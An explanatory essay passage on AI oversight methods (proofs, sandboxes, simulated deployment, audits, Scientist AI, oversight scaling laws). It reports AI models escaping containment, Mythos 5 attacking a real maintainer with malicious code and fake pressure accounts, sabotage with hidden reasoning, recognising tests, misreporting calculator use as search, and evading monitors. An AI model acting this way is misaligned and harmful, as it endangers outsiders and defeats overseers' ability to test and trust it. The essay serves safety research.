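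the probability of harm ≤ δ + *m*.

If δ is one in a million and *m* is 1%, the guarantee is about 1%. More computation may produce a proof with a smaller δ, but this barely changes the total. Lowering *m* takes evidence about patients, which more proof-writing labour can't provide. Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson raised this objection in the opening section.

One reply is to make the world model less specific. The hospital could require a proof that works for every clearance rate from 10% upwards. The AI would then have to limit the dose to 1 mg an hour, since 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. Ammann's programme is working on models that can express this kind of uncertainty. But the lower limit gives a patient with a healthy liver half as much of the drug, perhaps too little to work. Someone also still has to choose the range, and if it covers everything that might happen, there may be no useful action that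 anyone can prove safe.

Another reply is to watch for signs that the model is wrong. After three doses of 2 mg, the original model predicts 4.9 mg in the body, while the patient with liver damage has 5.4 mg. A monitor that compared blood tests with the prediction could detect the difference and switch to a backup program that stops the pump. Ammann includes such monitors in the plan. They work well when problems develop slowly, measurements are accurate and there is a safe way to stop. There is no such backup after an AI has sent an email or published the design of a toxin.

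Even an accurate model leaves things out. The pump might deliver the right dose of the wrong drug, or the patient might also be taking the same drug as a tablet. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Anthropic's proofs apply to particular entry points into the libraries, to inputs under 64 megabytes and to a model of one type of processor and operating system. A library could satisfy them and still return wrong answers. The seL4 project publishes a list of the assumptions behind its proofs, which is good practice because users can check whether they hold for their own systems. But nobody can list every assumption that a proof about a hospital would need, let alone one about a society.

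Proving exact properties of software was therefore limited mainly by labour, and AI has removed much of that limit in about a year. It is harder to classify what limits writing specifications. When people know what they want and only need to express it precisely, the limit is expert labour, and AI can help with that too. But some specifications depend on choices about acceptable risk or whose preferences count, and AI that writes better proofs cannot make those choices legitimate.

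More data and computation can make world models of engineered systems such as pumps more accurate, so a guarantee that depends on the model can still be very valuable. But it is impossible to prove mathematically that the model matches reality, so any promise of provable real-world safety that doesn't assume an accurate model is concept-limited.

The liver report falls mostly on the concept-limited side, because nobody has a mathematical definition of an honest and complete summary of 3,000 studies.

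## Simulation: testing AI in artificial worlds and simulating human deliberation

A regulator who cannot define an honest report can still watch how a model behaves. She could put it in an artificial world where it can do no damage, or run it through millions of simulated requests and count the failures. She could also try to find the definition by working out what people would conclude if they had centuries to think. All three proposals are called simulation, but cheaper computation has helped testing on simulated requests far more than the other two.

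### Raising an AI in a closed world

Jacob Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) proposed developing AI inside simulation sandboxes, or simboxes. A simbox is a virtual world, like a very detailed computer game, with no connection to anything outside. AI agents would grow up there and learn only what that world contains. Developers would watch how the agents treat one another, keep the designs that produce altruistic ones, adjust them and run the world again. Once a design had passed this test many times, developers would use it for AI in the real world. LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment". Cannell hopes to improve on the mechanisms that make people care about each other.

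Researchers can learn the most from a simulated agent after it has conquered its world, a test no one could safely run in reality. Until then, the agent may cooperate with its neighbours only because it needs them.

Earlier work on containment was mostly about how to stop an AI from escaping its computer. The simbox also relies on the agent's ignorance, since an agent raised in a simulated world without computers has no reason to suspect that it is running on one.

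Developers would have to pay for the world and for repeatedly training capable agents in it. One reader of Cannell's work doubted that anyone would spend the computation needed for a sufficiently rich world, and saw a conflict between making the world realistic and keeping the agent inside it. *Blog post review* (2022) suggests a more mundane reason for the neglect: Cannell put the ideas most relevant to alignment near the end of a long post, and many readers probably gave up before reaching them.

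Computation has become much cheaper since then, but models became capable by learning from enormous amounts of human text, which the simbox design rules out. That text includes discussions of AI testing and of simboxes, so a developer who wanted an ignorant agent would have to give it up and find another way to make the agent competitive. Even then, a design that produces kind agents in a simulated village might not do so when trained on other data. More computation would let developers simulate more villages, but it wouldn't settle whether the result carries over to other training data.

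Containment has also proved weaker than the proposal needs. Scientific American reported that in 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their containment, and Anthropic and Meta accidentally connected tests to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet, and it broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the fourth case. A simbox would need much better engineering than these tests had to contain an agent that had just conquered its simulated world.

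### What a run of clean tests proves

The second proposal is to test a finished model by simulating its job. Suppose the regulator wants to know how often a model invents a study when someone asks for a safety report. Software can generate realistic requests, supply the databases and replies that the model would see, and pass the results to a judge. This produces a failure rate, or an upper limit on one.

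Let *p* be the share of requests on which the model fails. The chance that *n* independent runs all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to *e*^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. If all *n* runs go well, the regulator can rule out any *p* that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The borderline case is *e*^(−*pn*) = 0.05, which gives *p* = ln 20/*n*, or about 3/*n*. So with 95% confidence, the failure rate is below 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below one in a million, she needs about three million runs without a failure.

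At an assumed price of one cent per run, that costs $30,000. If each run is a long agent task costing $10, it costs $30 million, which is expensive but affordable for a large developer. A limit of one in a million may still be too loose, because a service that handles a billion requests a day could stay within it and fail a thousand times a day.

The regulator needs more runs if the judge misses failures. If it notices only half of them, a clean record supports a limit of 6/*n*, so she needs six million runs. If it also raises a false alarm once in 1,000 runs, she has 6,000 transcripts to check by hand. People once had to write the scenarios and read every transcript, so labour limited the proposal long before the cost of computing mattered. Language models now do most of the writing and reading.

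### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

An ordinary test wastes information, because it records only whether the model failed. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times might get a harmful answer on the thousandth. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability and use it to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test:

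1. Take a sample of prompts and measure the elicitation probability *p* of each. For a specific harmful sentence, the model's own token probabilities give the answer in one pass, even if it is one in a billion.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are in the sample, and fit a straight line.
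4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in deployment, and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log *p* for the worst prompt by a constant, which is 0.75 in the invented example below.

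| Number of prompts | Chance that the worst prompt gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 340 |

Someone who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen no failure, and would have learned nothing about how fast the risk was growing.

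Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their sample sizes, 72% were. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so a minority of forecasts must have missed badly. Forecasts that are too low make a model look safer than it is. This happened only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

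They also wrote 100,000 sets of instructions assigning a model different jobs, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing the misaligned answer were off by five percentage points on average.

The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the real ones, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when they don't. They also did not check forecasts for billions of prompts, because that would have required running that many. In a hostile model, I expect the smoothness assumption to fail first. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a secret phrase, prompts without the phrase may show no rising risk to extrapolate. Finding that kind of failure would require a method that uses the model's internals, such as the Alignment Research Center's attempts to estimate the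 probability of rare outputs from the weights.

### What automated audits have found

Simulated deployments became routine with Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. One model, the auditor, invents a scenario for the target model and simulates everything else in it, including the user and the results of any software the target tries to run. A third model grades the transcript. In the first trial, Anthropic ran 14 leading models through 111 scenarios and found deception, cooperation with human misuse, and attempts to subvert oversight. Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

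Other audits found fewer problems. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether four models would sabotage research and confirmed no cases. In a later test, UK AISI gave models a history in which they had already begun to sabotage the work. When Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, continued the sabotage, its private reasoning was inconsistent with what it presented to the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for two earlier Claude models.

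Audits like these are good at finding kinds of failure but can't measure how common they are, because the auditor deliberately tries to cause failures. If a model misbehaves in 10% of scenarios designed to provoke misbehavior, its failure rate in ordinary use could be almost anything. The results also depend on the auditor. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that the behavior an automated auditor elicits can change with the background material it receives.

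### Replaying real conversations

To estimate actual rates of misbehaviour, OpenAI starts from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an older model, deleted its last reply and had the new model write a new one. Graders then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies. After the new model's release, the researchers ran the same graders on real traffic and compared the two counts. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations.

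In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, against 54% for OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before. The simulation's predicted rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. But many rates hardly changed between models, and across all 20 categories the simulation did no better overall than assuming the new model would behave like the old one.

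The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real software. With a perfect copy of the software, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The method caught calculator hacking in a retrospective test on GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it.

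Agents are harder to replay because they read files, run programs and change things. Williams and colleagues had a model imitate the tools for 120,000 recorded coding tasks by OpenAI staff. At first, another model mistook the imitation for the real thing 11.6% of the time. Giving the imitator the original transcript, a copy of the code and examples of past tool results raised this to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

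OpenAI sees an advantage in coverage that now grows with compute instead of manual effort. It also says the method is limited to behaviours that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a million replays.

### When the model recognises the test

More simulation runs help only if the model behaves in them as it would in deployment. A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than usual, or do something harmful that it would avoid if the consequences were real.

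Ordinary tests are easy to spot. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Replaying real conversations therefore largely removes the signs that a transcript comes from a test. Replay doesn't help with situations that have never come up in real traffic, which an auditor has to invent.

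Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to make invented scenarios more realistic by using more computation. At every turn, the auditor wrote four versions of its next move, revised each one twice using criticism from a copy of the target model, and kept the version that looked most like real use. The researchers then showed the target a finished audit next to a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. A target that could not tell them apart would choose the audit half the time.

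| Target model | Audit chosen as more realistic, ordinary Petri | With extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

Extra computation helped with every model, but all four could still usually pick out the audit. As the audits became more natural, they also drifted further from the behaviour they were meant to test. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used a similar amount of computation for longer audits, they found more misbehaviour but in less realistic conversations. The realistic audits also revealed different faults. Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse openly harmful requests but comply when the harm was buried in routine work, which a cruder audit could miss.

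### The July 2026 incident

An incident at AISI in July 2026 showed that a model can also mistake real people for part of a simulation. Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, was doing a hacking exercise with internet access, which AISI allowed at the time. In nine of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It had described the people it was attacking as "personas" in the exercise.

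In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the moment before the attack. They edited the model's notes on its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample, although when asked directly it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples. Its reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Järviniemi and colleagues think this was probably motivated reasoning that let the model finish its task.

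They then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The results of the models' commands were fabricated, and they also checked how often each model stated this in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
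| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret, because the model might have held back if it had believed the targets were real. The low figures for newer Claude models are just as hard to interpret. Those models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of its runs, so they may be better behaved or just better at recognising tests. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model says the situation is simulated. The July incident supports this recommendation, because Mythos 5 said that a real person was simulated.

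### What more runs cannot fix

If a model recognises a share *r* of its tests and always behaves well in those, only *n*(1 − *r*) of its *n* runs are informative, and the 3/*n* limit on its failure rate rises to 3/(*n*(1 − *r*)). If *r* is 89%, for example, three million clean runs support a limit of about one in 110,000 instead of one in a million. A developer could make up for this with about nine times as many runs, but if *r* is 100%, no number of runs is enough.

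Which tests a model recognises is also unlikely to be random. A chance to copy itself to an outside server or disable its monitoring is rare in a model's ordinary work but common in safety tests, so the most dangerous opportunities may be the ones that look most like tests. Some checks are also easier for a model to run than for a simulator to fake. A real website can prove its identity by signing a fresh message with a secret key, and a simulator could not forge that signature with any feasible amount of computation. In one of AISI's simulated exercises, Mythos 5 wrongly took a valid certificate as proof that it had reached the real GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The simulator had made up the result of the check. A model that could verify the signature by its own calculation would be harder to fool.

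Situations missing from the simulation weaken the evidence from clean runs, just as a wrong world model weakens a proof. If the simulation never produces situations that make up 1% of real use, even three million clean runs can't guarantee a failure rate below 1%. Compute therefore limits how well simulated deployment can measure fairly common failures in familiar situations. For rare failures by a model that can recognise tests, more runs can't reduce the error below a certain level. Reducing it further requires better simulations or a model that behaves the same whether or not it thinks anyone is watching.

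### Calculating what people would decide

The third proposal is to simulate people. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, calls it indirect normativity to specify an AI's values by describing a process that would find them, instead of listing them. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) turned this idea into a mathematical definition.

The definition models a person with the simplest programs that reproduce detailed records of how that person responds to things. In a hypothetical scenario, the simulated person has a comfortable virtual environment, an unlimited computer and as much time as they want. They can study, run experiments, consult copies of themselves and eventually write down a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome. The AI's goal is to make that score as high as possible. Christiano's later HCH replaced the one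 long deliberation with a tree of short ones.

Nobody could run this process. The AI would only estimate its result, much as a mathematician can have a reasonable opinion about an unproved theorem. Christiano thought the proposal was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he did not consider it an adequate solution. The usual objections were that exact predictions are infeasible and that nobody could say what counts as a good enough approximation.

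A modest simulation of human deliberation now looks affordable. If a person's inner monologue runs at five tokens a second for 16 hours a day, a thousand years of it comes to about 105 billion tokens. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, a language model could write that much for about $1 million. The difficulty is making the text match what the person would actually have thought.

### Why imitating people is not enough

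Language models seem like natural candidates for the simulated person because they learn to imitate human writing. But writing mostly records what people concluded, and many different ways of thinking could produce the same text. Those differences may not matter when a model writes one email, but they could matter a great deal when it simulates a century of reflection, and no training data shows what anyone would think after that long. Developers also train their models to be helpful assistants, which makes them less like any particular person.

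Small errors would accumulate. Suppose that on each simulated day an imitation has only a 0.1% chance of doing something the real person would not have done. The chance that it never does so in ten years is 0.999^3,650, or about 2.6%. Voting among copies corrected errors in the million-step puzzle, but here nobody could tell which vote was right.

Language models have had mixed results at imitating individual people, even over short periods. In 2024 Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model predicted each person's answers to a standard social survey about 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. In 2025 Peng, Toubia and colleagues tested similar "digital twins" in 19 studies and found an average correlation of only about 0.2 between a twin's answers and those of the person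 it imitated. Surveys measure opinions people already hold, so neither result shows whether a model's answers would change for the same reasons as the person's.

The Petri audits offer a rougher check of how well models simulate people, since the auditor model has to write the user's side of the conversation. When Opus 4.8 compared a real conversation with an ordinary audit, it judged the real one more realistic 98% of the time. Strange scenarios and badly imitated software probably account for some of that. But if models can't yet reliably imitate a user for 30 turns, there is little reason to trust them to simulate a thousand years of someone's moral development.

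Even if the imitation were perfect, the same person might reach different conclusions depending on which books they read first or whom they argued with, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one conclusion over another. If careful deliberation tends to converge, better models and more computation could bring the proposal closer to working. If it doesn't, the proposal is concept-limited, because there is no single answer for the simulation to find. Researchers could test an imitation of a month's study by comparing it with a real person, but they couldn't test an imitation of a thousand years of study this way.

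## Averaging over all explanations: the Scientist AI proposal

The proof about the drug pump did not protect the patient with a damaged liver because it relied on a single world model. Bayesian averaging, the basis of Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, avoids this reliance by keeping every explanation that fits the evidence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and gives reasons to expect its predictions to converge on the correct ones.

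### An average over three explanations

Suppose an AI agent helping to run a trial of the new medicine proposes doubling the dose. A few participants have had abnormal liver tests. The overseer considers three explanations for these results, and blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of causing serious liver damage. The numbers are invented.

| Explanation | Probability before the tests | Chance of these test results | Product | Probability after the tests | Chance of harm at double dose |
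|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The medicine does not affect the liver | 80% | 10% | 0.080 | 61.5% | 0.1% |
| It irritates the liver slightly | 15% | 20% | 0.030 | 23.1% | 2% |
| It is toxic above a certain dose | 5% | 40% | 0.020 | 15.4% | 30% |

The second column is the prior. Multiplying it by the third column, which measures how well the explanation fits the evidence, gives the product. Dividing each product by their total, 0.130, gives the posterior, which is the explanation's probability after the tests. The risk of doubling the dose is then

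0.615 × 0.1% + 0.231 × 2% + 0.154 × 30% ≈ 5.1%,

so the overseer blocks it. An overseer that used only the most likely explanation would have put the risk at 0.1% and approved. Ordinary training can make this mistake, because a network that settles on one of several good explanations scores as well as one that keeps them all.

In Scientist AI, the prior favours short explanations. Each extra bit needed to write an explanation down halves its prior probability, so an explanation ten bits longer than another starts with 1/1,024 as much weight.

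### Why nobody can calculate the exact average

The list of possible explanations soon becomes too long. There are about 4 × 10^18 ways to draw arrows of cause and effect among 10 variables without creating a loop, and about 2 × 10^72 among 20 variables. A realistic model of the trial would need far more than 20.

Evaluating even one explanation usually requires a long sum over everything the question leaves out. To calculate the probability that rain made the grass wet, for example, one has to consider snow, sprinklers and every combination of other causes. With 100 unstated yes-or-no facts, there are about 10^30 combinations.

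Describing how the world works can be much easier than drawing conclusions from that description. Bengio and colleagues point out that the rules of Go fit on a page of code, while playing well takes a large neural network. They therefore want one network to generate explanations and a second, the inference machine, to learn to answer questions from those explanations.

### How a generative flow network learns the weights

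A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds an object piece by piece and learns to produce each possible object with a probability proportional to a given weight. Here the objects are explanations, and the weight is the product in the table. One common training method works like this when each explanation can be built in only one order:

1. The network builds an explanation through a series of random choices. It might first choose "the medicine affects the liver", then "it is toxic above a certain dose".
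2. A program calculates the weight of the finished explanation, in this case 0.020.
3. The program multiplies the probability of those choices by *Z*, a running estimate of the total weight of all explanations, and compares the result with 0.020.
4. Training adjusts the choice probabilities and *Z* to reduce the mismatch, and the process repeats.

Once fully trained, the network samples "affects the liver" with probability 0.050/0.130, or 38.5%, and then "toxic" with probability 0.020/0.050, or 40%. The product is 15.4%, the posterior in the table.

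To see why this works in general, let *P*(*x*) be the probability that the network produces explanation *x*, and *w*(*x*) its weight. If no mismatch remains, *Z* × *P*(*x*) = *w*(*x*) for every *x*. Adding up over all explanations gives *Z* = Σ*w*(*x*), because the probabilities sum to 1, so training finds the total weight without anyone listing the explanations. *P*(*x*) is therefore *w*(*x*) divided by the total weight, which is exactly the posterior.

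The inference machine can then learn from examples simulated with the sampled explanations. Most of the computation happens during training, and each answer afterwards is quick. Developers can simulate as many examples as their computing power allows, so Bengio and colleagues expect computation, not data, to limit how closely the network approximates the posterior.

### The predictor as a guardrail

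Scientist AI is meant to be non-agentic, meaning it predicts what would happen without trying to bring anything about. It keeps no memory between questions, and its training never rewards it for changing the world. To check an agent's proposed action, it would generate plausible interpretations of a safety rule and estimate the probability that the action violates at least one of them. If the estimate is above a threshold, the surrounding software would block the action.

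Under the 2025 proposal, developers would first adapt existing language models as guardrails. For the full version, they would train a new model from scratch, because a model that imitates human writing might also pick up human drives such as self-preservation.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) also requires developers to separate facts from claims in the training data. A direct measurement counts as a fact, but a paper's statement that a medicine is safe enters the data only as "these authors wrote that the medicine is safe". Whether the medicine is safe becomes a hidden variable, which the predictor must estimate from all the data that the variable helps to explain. An overseer could then ask the predictor whether the claim is true instead of what a person would probably write about it. The 2026 paper sets out requirements for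 this conversion but does not supply an algorithm.

### What researchers have built

GFlowNets already work on small problems. Bengio and colleagues cite Deleu and colleagues, who used them to sample causal explanations of data, and Hu and colleagues, who fine-tuned language models with the same kind of objective to sample chains of reasoning. But as of 2025, researchers had tried the methods for sampling theories only in narrow domains, with explanations short enough for networks much smaller than the leading models.

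Money is now less of an obstacle. Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (September 2026) reported that the governments of Canada and Germany were providing another 300 million Canadian dollars.

In one experiment, LawZero researchers disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed a particular sentence. The models could identify the affected sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Some training methods cause similar disturbances, so a model might be able to tell when it is in training. This matters for any safety method that assumes a model behaves the same in training and in use, but the experiment does not test whether a network can average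 over explanations. LawZero's 2026 paper on the predictor makes a theoretical argument and does not include a trained Scientist AI.

### Whether training reaches the posterior

Let *P* be the exact posterior and *Q_t* the predictor after *t* training steps. The convergence claim is that the share of questions on which *Q_t* and *P* differ by more than a small margin falls to zero as *t* grows, and that the margin can also shrink to zero.

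The 2026 paper assumes this instead of proving it. From the assumption, Bengio and colleagues prove that unjustified confidence becomes rare. For example, the predictor will seldom be more than 95% sure of something to which the posterior gives less than 90%, because that would require a gap of more than five percentage points between the predictor and the posterior, which the assumption makes rare.

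The GFlowNet argument shows only that the posterior is the one perfect solution, and training may never reach it. Bengio and colleagues compare training to a visually impaired person's attempt to map the world's mountains with only an altimeter. The person can never be sure of having found them all. If the network in the drug trial never generated the toxic explanation, it would assign probabilities of 73% and 27% to the other two explanations, estimate the risk at 0.6%, and approve the double dose. The mismatch could be zero on every explanation it had tried, so the training score would not reveal the omission.

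Their remedy is to supply all existing human theories as candidates. This would help with a known kind of toxicity, but it cannot guarantee that the network finds a danger nobody has thought of. They also suggest estimating the predictor's error and leaving a safety margin. If the estimated risk is 0.6% and could be off by half a percentage point, the overseer should block the action. This works for small errors around explanations the network has found, but the error from a missing explanation is much harder to estimate.

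Nobody has shown how fast the error falls either, and Bengio and colleagues leave that to future work. With a proof of convergence but no rate, a developer would not know whether the error falls fast enough to be practical with the available compute, like curve 1 in the opening section, or far too slowly, like curve 2.

The claim is also about most questions, not all. An agent searching for a harmful action that the guardrail will approve is likely to look for the exceptions. The 2026 argument does not cover such adversarial questions.

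### Whether the posterior is right

Perfect convergence would give the best conclusion from the available data, but that conclusion may still be wrong. With only a few abnormal liver tests, the exact posterior risk is 5.1% whether or not the medicine is toxic. Only more data about the medicine can show whether it is.

The correct explanation must also be on the list. Bengio and colleagues assume that it is, and defend this by allowing explanations of any length in words, mathematics or computer code, which can in principle express every known scientific model. A long true explanation starts with less weight than a short false one, but enough informative data would reverse this.

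Limited computation makes this less reassuring. The 2025 proposal acknowledges that the network will underrate explanations whose consequences take a lot of computation to work out. This is often sensible. For example, a chemist makes better predictions about a large molecule with approximate rules than with equations too hard to solve. But if a danger shows up only in a calculation that takes a lot of computation, the network may give too little weight to the explanation that reveals it.

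### Who decides what counts as harm

Designers have to name the harmful event that the guardrail should prevent. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to people and say that a definition able to withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that the definition need not be perfect in their proposal, because only the guardrail uses it and the predictor is never trained to achieve or avoid the event.

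Averaging helps when a rule is ambiguous. If it is unclear whether "serious liver damage" includes damage that heals within a month, the predictor can consider both readings and the guardrail can block an action that is dangerous under either. But this makes the guardrail stricter, and it doesn't prevent harms that no reading includes. If the rule mentions only the liver, the agent may still propose a dose that damages the kidneys.

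Actions that each fall within a guardrail's risk limit can still add up to a large risk. If a guardrail approves 1,000 actions that each carry an independent 0.1% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. The 2026 paper therefore has to assume separately that the whole sequence of approved actions is safe when the guardrail uses the exact posterior. It also treats doing nothing as the safe option, which is wrong for a patient who needs a higher dose.

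### Whether a capable predictor stays free of goals

A predictor good enough to guard a powerful agent has to model planning and deception. It might learn to plan and deceive as well, for example by understating risks so that certain actions go ahead.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt this. A theory with a hidden agenda takes more bits to write down, which lowers its prior, and plotting would use computation that the network needs for accurate predictions. They also said the threat needed more research.

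The 2026 paper offers a theorem. It calls a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of harm by more than a set limit, compared with giving no answers. Imagine sorting all possible predictors into bands with similar scores on the training objective. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let *C* be the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

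the probability of getting a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the limit would be one in a billion. The limit holds because the dangerous share of each band is at most *C* × *R*, so the average over all bands is too.

The proposal depends on the two numbers, which nobody has measured. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users, with the guardrail wrongly approving 100 critical replies to each. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000. They offer this as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. The figure could still be badly misleading, because errors can share a cause. If one predictor in 100 had a blind spot that produced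 all the errors, then one in 100 would make all 10,000.

They expect *C* to be small because training is consequence-invariant: it never favours a predictor for what happens when people use its answers. Future events can appear in training only as things to predict. This removes an obvious incentive to manipulate the world, but a goal could still arise by accident alongside accurate prediction. The predictor must also show the explanations behind its answers, which could expose a hidden plan, but Bengio and colleagues accept that some of its knowledge might never appear in words.

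The argument does suggest a useful way to test the claim that *R* is small. Researchers could train many predictors, group them by score and search each group for dangerous behaviour. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it.

Even a predictor without goals has to be as capable as the agent it guards. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a Scientist AI cannot reliably filter every harmful prompt for a more powerful agent, and questions why anyone would use the untrusted agent if the two are equally capable. The 2025 Scientist AI proposal answers partly that companies may deploy such agents whether or not it is wise, and a guardrail would then be better than nothing. *AI Safety* (2026) would add independent checks around the predictor. If an agent proposed a software patch, for instance, the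 predictor's risk estimate would be one of several controls, so a single missed explanation would be less likely to let a harmful patch through.

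## Whether more compute helps the overseer more than the overseen

A guardrail like Scientist AI has to be about as capable as the agent it checks, so it has to improve whenever the agent does. Debate, amplification and AI judges face the same problem. Cheaper computation makes them affordable, but developers also use it for the systems that need overseeing.

Curve 1 in the opening section, where the error after *B* passes is 0.5/√*B*, is for a policy that never changes. Suppose that a policy trained with *P* times as much compute as today's hides its mistakes better, so that the error becomes 0.5/√(*B*/*P*). The regulator's 10,000 passes over the liver report give an error of 0.5% with today's policy but 5% with one trained on 100 times the compute. If computation becomes 100 times cheaper and both sides spend as much money as before, she can make a million passes, but her error will be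 0.5%, the same as today. Actual methods may do better or worse, depending on how much each side's skill improves with extra capability.

### Separate ratings for overseer and overseen

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured this with Elo ratings, which are used in chess to predict who will win. An overseer rated *E* points below its opponent wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(*E*/400)), so a 400-point deficit means odds of ten to one against the overseer.

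Each model got two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as the model trying to evade oversight. Engels and colleagues plotted both against the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They expected skill in a game to be flat below some minimum general ability, rise in a straight line, and level off once a model plays perfectly. A simple counting game showed this pattern. The table covers four games closer to real oversight. Its last column gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the overseen model's general rating is 400 points higher, allowing for intermediate overseers where they help.

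| Game | Overseer's task | Whose skill rises faster with general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer in a group by discussion | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden sabotage in a program | Overseen | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | Overseer | 9.4% |

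In three of the four games, extra general ability helped the overseer more than the overseen. In debate and the wargame, the overseen side's skill hardly rose with general ability. But the overseer still usually lost at a gap of 400 points. Debate looks like an exception only because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time.

The Backdoor Code results are less discouraging than their slope suggests. Stronger models produced more working backdoors, but their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection than weaker models' were.

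These percentages are rough. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so every estimate at 400 points extends the fitted lines beyond the data. The models were also prompted to misbehave, so their behavior may be a poor guide to how a model that has learned to deceive would act.

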